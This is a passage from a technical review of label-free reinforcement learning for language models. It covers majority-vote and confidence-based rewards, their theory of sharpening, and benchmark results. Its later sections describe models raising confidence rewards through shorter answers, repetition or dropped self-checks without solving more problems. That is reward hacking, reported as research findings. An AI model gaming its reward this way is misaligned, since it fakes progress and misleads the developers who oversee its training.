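Both rewards favour the wrong answer, but EMPO penalises the correct responses only about a quarter as much and puts most of the penalty on the stray 20. When the answers are more scattered, EMPO can even reinforce an answer that loses the vote. An answer gets a positive advantage whenever its share exceeds the group's average reward, which is the sum of the squared shares. Suppose five of 16 rollouts end in 15, four end in 12 and the other seven all differ. The average reward is then 0.19, so 12, with a share of 0.25, gets a positive advantage.

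EMPO's average reward is roughly the chance that two independent responses have the same answer, while RLSC's is the chance that they have the same text. Raising EMPO's average reward generally lowers the semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of responses in cluster c. The eight rollouts have a semantic entropy of 0.97 nats. EMPO skips problems whose semantic entropy is above an upper threshold, because the answers are too scattered to trust. It also skips problems below a lower threshold, because further training on them could make the model overconfident. EMPO leaves out the KL penalty.

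Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained models on 20,000 mathematics problems that were separate from the test questions, using seven responses per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with true answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 28.1% to 42.1%, almost the same score as with true answers. Rewarding agreement can therefore work without access to the test questions.

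General-purpose models were also trained with EMPO on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, while training with true answers gave 54.5%. But the untrained model scored 46.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, so most of the gain was available without training. The benefit of training was clearer for the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.4% with the examples and 58.8% after EMPO.

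### Checking whether the steps lead to the answer

TTRL and EMPO give two responses with the same answer the same reward, even if one reached it by luck. CoVo also uses the intermediate reasoning. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) split each response into T steps and measure, before each step, the probability the model assigns to each final answer found in the sampled responses. From these probabilities they compute two numbers, consistency and volatility, which give CoVo its name.

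- Consistency, Con, is the fraction of the T points at which the response's own answer is the most probable one.
- Volatility, Vol, is the position of the last point at which some other answer is more probable, counted from zero and divided by T.

Suppose a response has five such points, numbered 0 to 4, and a rival answer is ahead at points 0 and 2. The response's consistency is 3/5, or 0.6, and its volatility is 2/5, or 0.4. If the rival is ahead only at point 0, consistency is 0.8 and volatility is 0. On problems from MATH and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that correct responses tended to settle on their answer early, while incorrect ones took longer.

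All G responses that share an answer receive the same reward:

(1/G) · ‖Σᵢ Conᵢ · (cos Volᵢ, sin Volᵢ)‖

In this formula, each response is an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the combined arrow divided by G. If the two responses in the example share an answer, the reward is 0.69, just below their average consistency of 0.70. Volatility affects the reward only when it differs between responses with the same answer, because the lengths of arrows pointing in the same direction add up. Two arrows can be at most one radian apart, so volatility can lower the reward by at most 12%, and the reward depends mostly on consistency.

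Dividing by G also means that an answer's popularity does not directly increase its reward. A single response ending in 12 can receive a higher reward than four ending in 15 if its steps point more consistently to 12 than theirs do to 15. CoVo adds a bonus for less probable reasoning steps to keep the responses varied enough to compare.

CoVo's measured benefit over TTRL's plain vote is very small. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 63.6% to 68.2% with CoVo, 67.8% with TTRL and 67.4% with EMPO. CoVo's lead over TTRL is two problems out of 500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved one more problem with CoVo than with TTRL, and three fewer than with GRPO using true answers.

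### Letting several models vote

Sixty-four responses from one model can all reflect the same misconception. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, therefore combined the votes of four models from different developers, in a method they call reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback (RLCCF). Each model writes 16 responses, and the pseudo-label is the answer a with the largest weighted total:

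Σₙ SCₙ · (number of times model n answered a)

SCₙ is the self-consistency of model n, the share of its responses that give its most common answer. Each model then trains on its own 16 responses, and a response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the shared pseudo-label.

The weights can change which answer wins. Suppose three models answer a problem four times each. Model A always answers 12, model B answers 15 twice and gives two other answers once each, and model C answers 15 three times and 20 once. In a plain count, 15 wins by five votes to four. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.75 for the three models, 12 wins by 4 to 3.25. The weighting helps if consistent models are more often right, but it would give a consistently wrong model just as much influence.

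Yuan and colleagues trained on 700 MATH problems without answers and gave every method in the table 64 votes per problem. The figures are percent accuracy, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | TTRL | EMPO | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
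| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Vote of all four | 48.7 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.9 |

Each model did better with RLCCF than with TTRL, but by at most about 1.5 points. The difference was clearer in the four models' joint vote, which became slightly less accurate after TTRL trained each model on its own votes but improved by 2.2 points after RLCCF. Without the self-consistency weights, RLCCF raised the joint vote's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

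The argument for RLCCF assumes that the models' errors are independent and average out. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable because the models differ in architecture and training data. But language models learn from much of the same public text, so they probably share some errors that adding more models would not remove.

### Votes on questions the model wrote

Some systems use the vote to train on problems that no person wrote. A proposer model writes problems, and a solver model answers each one several times and learns from its majority answer. According to He and colleagues, R-Zero rewards the proposer most when the solver is about 50% confident, and penalizes repetition. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as ungrounded because the model generates both the questions and the answers. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025),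 the proposer receives only a topic, such as arithmetic, and earns a reward for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. The solver's answers serve as both the answer key and the measure of difficulty. A split vote could mean that a problem is usefully hard, or that it is badly posed and has no right answer.

### What has to be true for the vote to work

Many different responses can end in the same answer. The probability that a model gives answer a is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in a:

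q(a) = Σ p(y), over all responses y whose final answer is a

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the vote, calls this summing "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths. The majority reward treats the answer with the largest q(a) as correct. The correct answer can win the vote without having more than half of the probability. If it has 15% and no other answer has more than 10%, a vote over enough samples will select it.

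*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect the most common answer to be correct: several valid lines of reasoning can reach the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. This doesn't hold when many responses share a mistake, such as the same misreading of a question. *CITE* (2026), which develops a statistical test for when to stop sampling, treats which answer is most probable as a fact about the model, separate from whether that answer is correct.

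Even when the assumption holds, the most common answer in a finite sample can be wrong. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in probability between the correct answer and the runner-up. Its bound for a success rate of 1 − δ is 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples. For a 95% chance of picking the correct answer, that is about 67 samples when the gap is 30 percentage points and about 600 when it is 10. Fewer samples can be enough, so TTRL's 64 will often work for gaps smaller than 30 points too.

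If the model's most probable answer is wrong, more samples only make the majority vote more likely to choose it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls the result a "confident shared error".

### Agreement compared with confidence

Certainty-based rewards instead depend on the more confident responses within a group being correct more often. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose a model has six ways of reaching 12, each with a probability of 0.1, and one way of reaching 15, with a probability of 0.2. The vote favours 12, which has a total probability of 0.6, but a reward for whole-response probability favours the response ending in 15.

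Confidence can also point to the correct answer when the majority vote is wrong. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight responses and five different answers. The most common answer has three votes but low confidence, while the correct answer has two votes but higher total confidence. The paper's method weights each vote by the confidence of the response's reasoning steps.

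A majority vote gives a strong signal that is either right or wrong for the whole problem. If the most common answer is correct, the majority reward is identical to the reward from an answer key, and its correlation with correctness within the group is 1. If the most common answer is wrong, the correlation is negative whenever the group contains any correct responses. It is −0.77 for the eight rollouts in which 15 beats 12. Confidence usually has a much weaker relationship with correctness, as in the gradient-norm figures from Wen and colleagues, and the direction of that relationship can vary from problem to problem. However, a confidence reward still gives a signal when the vote is unanimous, while the majority reward gives none.

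In mathematics, the stronger signal has usually improved accuracy more. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the same models with TTRL and Intuitor and averaged the resulting accuracy over the 2024 and 2025 AIME, AMC and MATH500.

| Model | Before (%) | Intuitor (%) | TTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.5 | 28.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9 | 37.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 52.1 | 58.2 |

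Both TTRL and Zhao and colleagues' results favor the majority reward, but TTRL's lead is five to eight points, while Zhao and colleagues found a lead of about two points on MATH500. All these benchmarks have short answers that a program can compare, which is where voting works best.

### Sampling costs and comparable answers

A reliable vote needs many responses. TTRL samples 64 per problem at each step, while the Intuitor runs of Zhao and colleagues used seven. Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 episodes on the AIME. If an episode is one pass through the 30 questions, each model generated about 154,000 responses. Updating on only half of them reduces the computation needed for training but not for generation. EMPO used only 7 to 12 responses per problem, although a vote among so few is more likely to miss the most probable answer when the second most probable is close behind. RLCCF splits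 64 responses among four models, but it must then train all four.

A vote also requires a program that can find the final answer and recognize when two answers are the same. He et al. point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for this. Even in mathematics, if three correct answers are written as 0.5, 1/2 and "one half", a program that compares only text would count one vote for each, and a wrong answer with two votes would win.

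For its general questions, EMPO used a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether two answers meant the same. This extends the method beyond numerical answers but makes the reward depend partly on a second model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that training is still unsupervised because the second model compares answers without judging whether they are correct. The second model's mistakes can still change which answer gets the highest reward, by splitting a correct answer into several small clusters or merging different wrong answers into a large one.

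## What do both kinds of reward do to the spread of the model's answers?

Rewarding confidence and rewarding agreement both concentrate probability on outputs the model already preferred, whether or not they are correct. He et al. call this effect sharpening and derive it from the KL-regularized objective. The majority reward concentrates probability on one final answer, regardless of the reasoning that leads to it, while a reward for log-probability concentrates it on particular responses.

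### One step of the majority reward

He and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled. They apply it repeatedly, using the current policy as the reference each time. Because the majority reward is either 1 or 0, an exact step, meaning one that reaches the best policy, multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone until the rescaling. If the majority answer starts with a share p of the probability, its new share is

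p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The same result is simpler in terms of odds, because the rescaling cancels:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer on 40% of its attempts, the correct answer on 35%, and many rare answers on the other 25%. The odds of the wrong answer are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With β = 1, an exact step multiplies these odds by 2.72, to 1.81, which raises the wrong answer's share to 64%. The other shares shrink in proportion, so the correct answer's share falls to 21%.

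Under EMPO's graded reward, a kind of soft vote, each response's reward is its answer's share, q. An exact step multiplies each answer's share by exp(q/β), then rescales the shares to sum to 1. The factor is 1.49 for the wrong answer, 1.42 for the correct one and about 1 for each rare answer. The table shows how the shares change under both rewards from the same starting point.

| Exact steps | Majority reward: wrong (%) | Majority reward: correct (%) | Soft vote: wrong (%) | Soft vote: correct (%) |
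|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| 1 | 64 | 21 | 44 | 37 |
| 2 | 83 | 10 | 49 | 38 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 | 54 | 37 |
| 9 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 | 96 | 4 |

Under the soft vote, the correct answer becomes more likely at first because probability shifts from the rare answers to the two most common ones, one correct and one wrong. Once the rare answers are nearly gone, the wrong answer can gain probability only if the correct one loses it. The soft vote takes about three times as many steps as the majority reward to do the same damage. Three steps of the majority reward also reduce the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct (pass@8) from 97% to 28%.

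### Convergence to one answer

He and colleagues extend this calculation to a whole training run in their Theorem 1, which rests on two assumptions.

- **Stable majority:** the same answer wins the vote at every step.
- **Steady progress:** every update raises the majority's share. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact step's result.

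According to the theorem, the majority's share then converges to 1 geometrically. With exact steps, the combined share of all other answers eventually falls to e^(−1/β) of its previous value at each step, or about 37% when β is 1.

The odds give a short proof. After k exact steps, the majority's odds are e^(k/β) times their starting value, which grows without limit, so its share approaches 1. Real updates cover only part of the distance. If an update covers a fraction η of it, and α stands for e^(1/β), the odds grow by a factor of at least

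1 + η(α − 1) / (α(1 − η) + η)

This factor is above 1 and does not depend on the majority's current share, so the odds still grow at least geometrically. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, they grow by at least 6.7% per update.

The published proof instead tracks the combined share of the other answers, and one of its inequalities appears to be reversed. The inequality requires this share to shrink at least as fast in earlier steps as it does in the limit, but it actually shrinks more slowly. In the example, the first exact step cuts the share from 60% to 36%, a factor of 0.59 rather than the limiting factor of 0.37. The theorem's conclusion still holds because the odds argument does not need that inequality.

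The theorem also implies that the final policy gives zero probability to responses that don't end in the majority answer, and keeps the original proportions among those that do. If the starting model reached that answer by algebra twice as often as by trial and error, the final model would too. In theory, then, the majority reward removes variety in the answers but not in the reasoning that leads to the majority answer.

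### Does the initial favourite always win?

The assumption of a stable majority is hard to meet when two answers have similar probabilities. In the 40%–35% example, the correct answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of votes among eight responses and about 30% of votes among 64. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, a vote with enough responses selects the model's most probable answer with high probability.

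In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the assumption by averaging the reward over all the votes that the policy could produce. They prove that a more probable answer always has a higher average reward, for any vote among two or more responses. This holds because, for any outcome in which the less probable answer is ahead, the outcome with the two counts swapped is more likely. Training on the average reward therefore leads to the answer that was most probable at the start. With only two responses and ties broken at random, an answer's average reward equals its share, so the soft vote behaves like a majority vote between two responses.

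An average leaves out the effect of chance on individual votes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures that effect by simulating a question with two close leading answers and eight responses per vote. The answer that started in second place won in 30% of runs. A few early votes usually settle the outcome, because once either answer has a clear lead, the reward widens it.

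Hwang and colleagues also trained small language models on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. They counted a question as settled once one letter reached 95% probability. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 settled questions later changed its answer. When 64 questions shared parameters, the answer that was most probable at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. These percentages depend on the questions, which the researchers chose to cover a range of gaps between the top two answers. Still, they suggest that training more reliably concentrates the model on some answer than on the one it first favoured. Chance can therefore change whether the model's final answer is correct, in either direction.

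The end state also depends on whether the reference model is fixed. In the derivation by He and colleagues, it moves with the policy, so the KL penalty never pulls the model back to its starting point. If the reference stayed at the starting model, the majority reward with β = 1 would raise the wrong answer in the example to only 64%. GRPO pushes harder because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the responses become unanimous. By Mroueh's analysis of GRPO with a fixed reference, the odds settle where they equal the starting odds times exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))), apart from a small stabilizing constant. In the example, the wrong answer would settle at about 66% with β = 2, but would rise to nearly 100% with β = 1. He and colleagues tested a KL penalty with the majority reward at β = 0.005, which by this calculation is far too low to preserve much spread.

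### What confidence rewards concentrate

If the reward is a response's log-probability, the factor exp(reward/β) becomes p(y)^(1/β). The best policy is then proportional to

p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, before most of the label-free methods described here appeared. With β = 1, the update squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. If each later step takes both its reward and its reference from the latest policy, the ratio rises to 16 and then to 256.

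Repeated steps can change which final answer is most likely. In the earlier example, the model had six ways of reaching 12, each with probability 0.1, and one way of reaching 15, with probability 0.2. At first, 12 is three times as likely as 15. After one exact step it is only 1.5 times as likely, because squaring gives 6 × 0.01 against 0.04. Counting only these two answers, 15 has 73% of the probability after two steps and 98% after three. The majority reward would have led the same model to 12.

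He and colleagues give the corresponding result for the other certainty-based rewards. Rewarding the average log-probability of a response's tokens multiplies the response's probability by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, a response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 gains 12.5% relative to one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8, whatever their lengths. A token-entropy reward multiplies the probability by exp(−average entropy/β). RLSC's reward is the response's probability, p(y), so it multiplies that probability by exp(p(y)/β). For the 300-token response with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, that factor is practically 1, so under this formula the reward noticeably affects only responses that are already fairly probable.

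### A common form

He and colleagues also write most intrinsic rewards as versions of one formula:

r = ψ( (σ/|I|) · Σᵢ H(qᵢ, πᵢ) )

Here H(q, π) = −Σ q(v) ln π(v) is the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution q and the model's distribution π. It is low when the model gives high probability to whatever the anchor favours. The sum runs over a set I, which contains either the token positions in the response or a single item, the distribution over final answers. The sign σ is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function.

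| Reward | Distribution | Anchor | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Next token | Uniform | + |
| Negative token entropy | Next token | The model's own distribution | − |
| Average log-probability | Next token | All probability on the token written | − |
| Response probability | Next token | All probability on the token written | − |
| EMPO's answer share | Final answer | All probability on the response's answer | − |
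| Majority | Final answer, pushed to its most likely value | All probability on the response's answer | − |

EMPO's reward can be derived from the formula. When all of the anchor's probability is on answer a, the cross-entropy is −ln q(a), where q(a) is the answer's share. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives q(a), which is EMPO's reward.

For the rewards with a minus sign, He and colleagues argue that more probable responses earn higher rewards. An exact step multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities by exp(reward gap/β), so the more probable response increases its advantage and keeps it in the next step. They present this as a proof sketch, but more probable responses do not always earn higher rewards. A response of ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, is far more probable than one of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, yet the longer response has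 the higher average log-probability. Average rewards therefore favour responses with high confidence per token, which are not necessarily the most probable.

This argument does not cover self-certainty, the one reward with a plus sign. Self-certainty does not depend on how likely the written tokens were, so an improbable response can still score highly. He et al. still expect it to sharpen the model, because it penalizes widely spread distributions, but they acknowledge that it needs a separate analysis. Sharpening need not produce a single favourite, because self-certainty can score a near coin-flip higher than a clear favourite, as in the earlier four-token example.

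### A check on four problems

He et al. tested the theorem by training on four randomly chosen MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave the majority answer.

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 25 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 12.7 | 39.4 | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| 187 | 6.6 | 18.5 | 89.8 | 99.0 |
| 262 | 15.1 | 39.8 | 95.9 | 99.4 |
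| 122 | 11.3 | 33.6 | 92.2 | 98.5 |

The majority answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. Its odds grew by an average of 14% to 18% per step, depending on the problem, which fits the prediction of roughly geometric growth. But a stable majority is much more likely with votes this large than with the eight responses per problem in He and colleagues' usual experiments.

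In another test, they took one vote among eight responses for each of 1,024 prompts, then made 1,024 updates without voting again. The majority reward reached its maximum, as the formula for an exact step predicts when β is small. But accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. The formula does not predict this, because a model that had merely settled on its initial majority answers should still solve the problems on which those answers were right.

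The theory treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one can change the answers to others. The derivation also depends on a KL term, which the default experiments did not have. With β set to zero, the formula would put all the probability on the majority answer in a single exact step. Real updates are small, which limits the change at each step much as a penalty for leaving the current policy would. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analysed training on a single problem without a KL term and also found that the model almost always converges on the answer that was most probable at the start, unless training includes a strong enough term to keep its answers varied.

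### Why sharpening can raise accuracy

Huang and colleagues suggest that sharpening can help, even though it adds no information about the problem, because models have knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom reveals. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model and prompt. If probable responses tend to be good, training can make the model produce them directly, without a long search each time.

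A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the starting model's most probable response (or responses, if several tie). Once a single response has more than half the probability, choosing the most likely token at every step always produces it.

The number of samples this takes depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to its most probable response. In the worst case, the number grows with the average of one over that probability. A response with a probability of 1% contributes 100 to the average, while the 300-token response from earlier would contribute about 5 × 10¹³. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is strict and prove weaker versions that accept nearly optimal responses. Voting only requires sampling the most common answer, which is much easier because many different responses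 can end in the same answer and their probabilities add up. An answer with a 40% share turns up in almost any sample of eight responses.

Their guarantees for reinforcement learning also require a margin, with the most probable response at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/γ², so near-ties again require many samples.

Huang and colleagues first tested the idea without training. They sampled up to 50 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest total log-probability. This beat a single random response for every combination of model and task they tried. Because the method compares responses to the same prompt, the result supports GRPO's requirement that confidence predict correctness within a group. The method improved less consistently on greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Choosing by average log-probability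 or by majority vote generally gave larger gains.

They then fine-tuned two models on the responses selected from 50 samples. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by a relative 19% on MATH and 12% on a set of logic questions, but by only 2% on GSM8K, compared with greedy decoding from the original model. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because each comes from the best checkpoint of its training run.

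In some of the tests without training, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was a weak starting model, whose probabilities gave little guidance. The other was that the most probable responses could be too short. On GSM8K, those from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, often left out the reasoning needed to reach the right answer.

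## How does training on confidence go wrong?

Training on confidence can fail in two ways. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. The model can also raise its confidence score by changing how it writes, for example by stopping early or repeating itself, without solving more problems.

Van Niekerk and colleagues, who developed RLSF, warn that it may strengthen confident mistakes that come from gaps in a model's pretraining data. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which introduced RENT, concedes that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically", but reports that confidence generally correlates with accuracy.

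### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems drawn at random from MATH500. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight rollouts per pass. They rewarded the average log-probability of the response and tracked the model's answer under greedy decoding during training.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident in its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was right. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. With so few problems, the true share of answers whose correctness changes could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

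The result depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was correct. For the two problems the model learned to solve, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the most confident rollout was usually right. Greedy decoding can miss the most confident response because it chooses one token at a time, which doesn't always produce the highest average log-probability. For the problem the model got worse at, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong. A confidence reward can correct an error, but only if a correct response already tends to score highest.

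### Raising confidence without solving anything

RLSC rewards a product of token probabilities, so every extra token lowers the reward, and long responses score poorly even when each token is highly probable. Suppose a model can answer a problem with either a 20-token guess, whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8, or a 200-token solution, whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95. The guess has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, and the solution 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035, so the guess earns over 300 times the reward. The solution's tokens would each need a probability of about 0.978 to earn the same reward as the guess.

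If one of eight rollouts is the guess and the other seven are solutions like this one, GRPO gives the guess a large advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a lone correct response graded against an answer key.

A similar problem affects some training with labels. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested rewarding a model for the probability it gave a reference answer after writing out its reasoning. When answers were long, this probability was so close to zero that the models learned nothing, but rewarding the log-probability still worked. The log-probability reward also shortened the reasoning at first, even though it scored only the answer, so responses can get shorter even when the reward isn't a product over the whole response.

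Averaging entropy over tokens removes the direct penalty on length but favours repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next copy almost perfectly, so repeated tokens have very low entropy and lower the average. In the following example, the reasoning has 40 tokens at 0.6 nats each, the answer has 10 tokens at 0.1 nats each, and the repeated text has 150 tokens at 0.02 nats each.

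| Response | Tokens | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| The same, then repetition | 200 | 28 | 0.14 |
| Answer alone | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The repetition cuts the average entropy by almost three quarters and leaves the answer unchanged. The last row shows that an averaged reward can also favour short responses. If the model is just as sure of its answer without the reasoning, it can lower its average entropy by omitting it.

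### Five rewards on one model

He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 math problems and tuning the settings separately for each reward. They tracked response length, entropy and accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Response probability | Responses became too short |
| Average log-probability | Responses filled with repetition |
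| Negative token entropy | Responses filled with repetition |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |

Training on self-certainty or the majority vote did not collapse within one pass over the data. He et al. suggest that self-certainty pushes the model less hard than the other confidence rewards because it only moves the model away from a uniform distribution. The majority vote ignores token probabilities, so padding or shortening an answer doesn't directly raise the reward.

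They also suggest that correcting for length would probably fix the reward for response probability, but the correction seems to replace one fault with another. The average log-probability is already that reward corrected for length, and it led to repetition in the same comparison.

Averaging over tokens doesn't reliably prevent short responses either. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it on 6,753 programming problems. They tested four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens. With each one, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 when the reward came from running test cases. Their measure of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. The model's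 reasoning was very long at the start, so shortening it may have been the easiest way to raise average confidence.

He and colleagues found that training settings affected how soon the collapse came. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes responses more varied, delayed it for the rewards based on response probability, log-probability and entropy. Sampling 16 or more rollouts per problem made it happen sooner. Dividing each batch into many small updates had the same effect, because the later updates then used confidence scores from an older version of the model. A weak KL penalty did not prevent it. The self-certainty reward was much less sensitive to the number of rollouts and the size of the updates, but it also improved the model less.

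### Early gains from format

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at why accuracy rises before it falls. They trained several Qwen models on the MATH training problems, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. With self-certainty as the reward, three of the models had these percentage accuracies on MATH500.

| Step | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
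|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 |

Qwen2.5-3B improved for 20 steps, about a third of one pass over the data, but by step 60 it was worse than before training. The same model collapsed sooner with two other rewards, before step 20 with average log-probability and before step 40 with token entropy. The instruction-tuned version got worse from the start. Only the mathematics model kept improving, which the paper attributes to the model's stronger knowledge of the subject.

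The early gain came almost entirely from better formatting. An answer was marked correct only if the model put it in a box, as instructed in the prompt, so the paper also counted correct answers outside the box. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500.

| Step | Right, in the box | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

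By step 20, 28 more of the model's answers were marked correct, but two fewer were actually right. By step 40, it had lost another 28 right answers. The paper reports a final total of 235 right answers, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the two figures appear to be swapped. The loss is therefore about half as large as the paper states.

On one problem from the paper, training on token entropy first helped Qwen3-1.7B and then hurt it. The task was to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The correct remainder is −13x + 3. Before training, the model found this after about 2,800 tokens, then kept rechecking it until it hit the length limit and never gave a final answer. After 40 training steps, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 steps, it added up 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x as −5x instead of −13x and gave the wrong answer without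 checking.

### Fewer second thoughts

*No Free Lunch* attributes the later losses to a decline in "transitional words", such as "but", "wait", "suppose" and "alternatively". These words often come where the model could continue in several ways, so they have high entropy, and rewarding confidence makes them rarer. At first, this stops the model from checking a finished answer over and over. Later, it also removes checks that would have caught a mistake.

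The word counts fit this explanation only loosely, so something else must account for part of the loss in accuracy. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words in Qwen2.5-3B's responses fell from 0.007 to 0.003 in the first 40 steps and then barely changed, while accuracy dropped another seven points. In Qwen3-4B's responses, the frequency was the same at step 80 as at step 20, but accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.2%.

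The effect of shorter reasoning also depends on the response limit. With token entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B improved from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over 80 steps, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the 2025 AIME. The limit was 3,072 tokens for MATH500 and 20,480 for the AIME. Shorter reasoning probably helped the model finish within the tighter limit but hurt it on harder problems where it had plenty of tokens. The AIME has few problems, so the fall is a rough estimate.

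### Does starting entropy predict the outcome?

*No Free Lunch* argues that the instruction-tuned model didn't benefit because its entropy was low before training. The researchers tested this by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then training each blend on self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model started with an entropy of at least 0.489 and improved markedly. The blend with 20% started at 0.436 and improved little or not at all, like the instruction-tuned model, which started at 0.377.

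Entropy may not be the cause, since a blend closer to the instruction-tuned model probably also makes fewer format errors and so has less to gain from fixing them. Instruction-tuned models can still benefit. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by four points on MATH.

He and colleagues reply that entropy alone can't predict when sharpening will help. In their majority-vote experiments, the base versions of a Qwen model and a Llama model started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions, but the base models' rewards became unreliable sooner. If high entropy protected a model's reasoning, those rewards should have stayed reliable longer. They conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine whether it succeeds.

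The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns how much a model gains early on and the other concerns how long those gains last. A base model can have both more format errors to fix and less reliable answers to reinforce.

### Rewarding short responses on purpose

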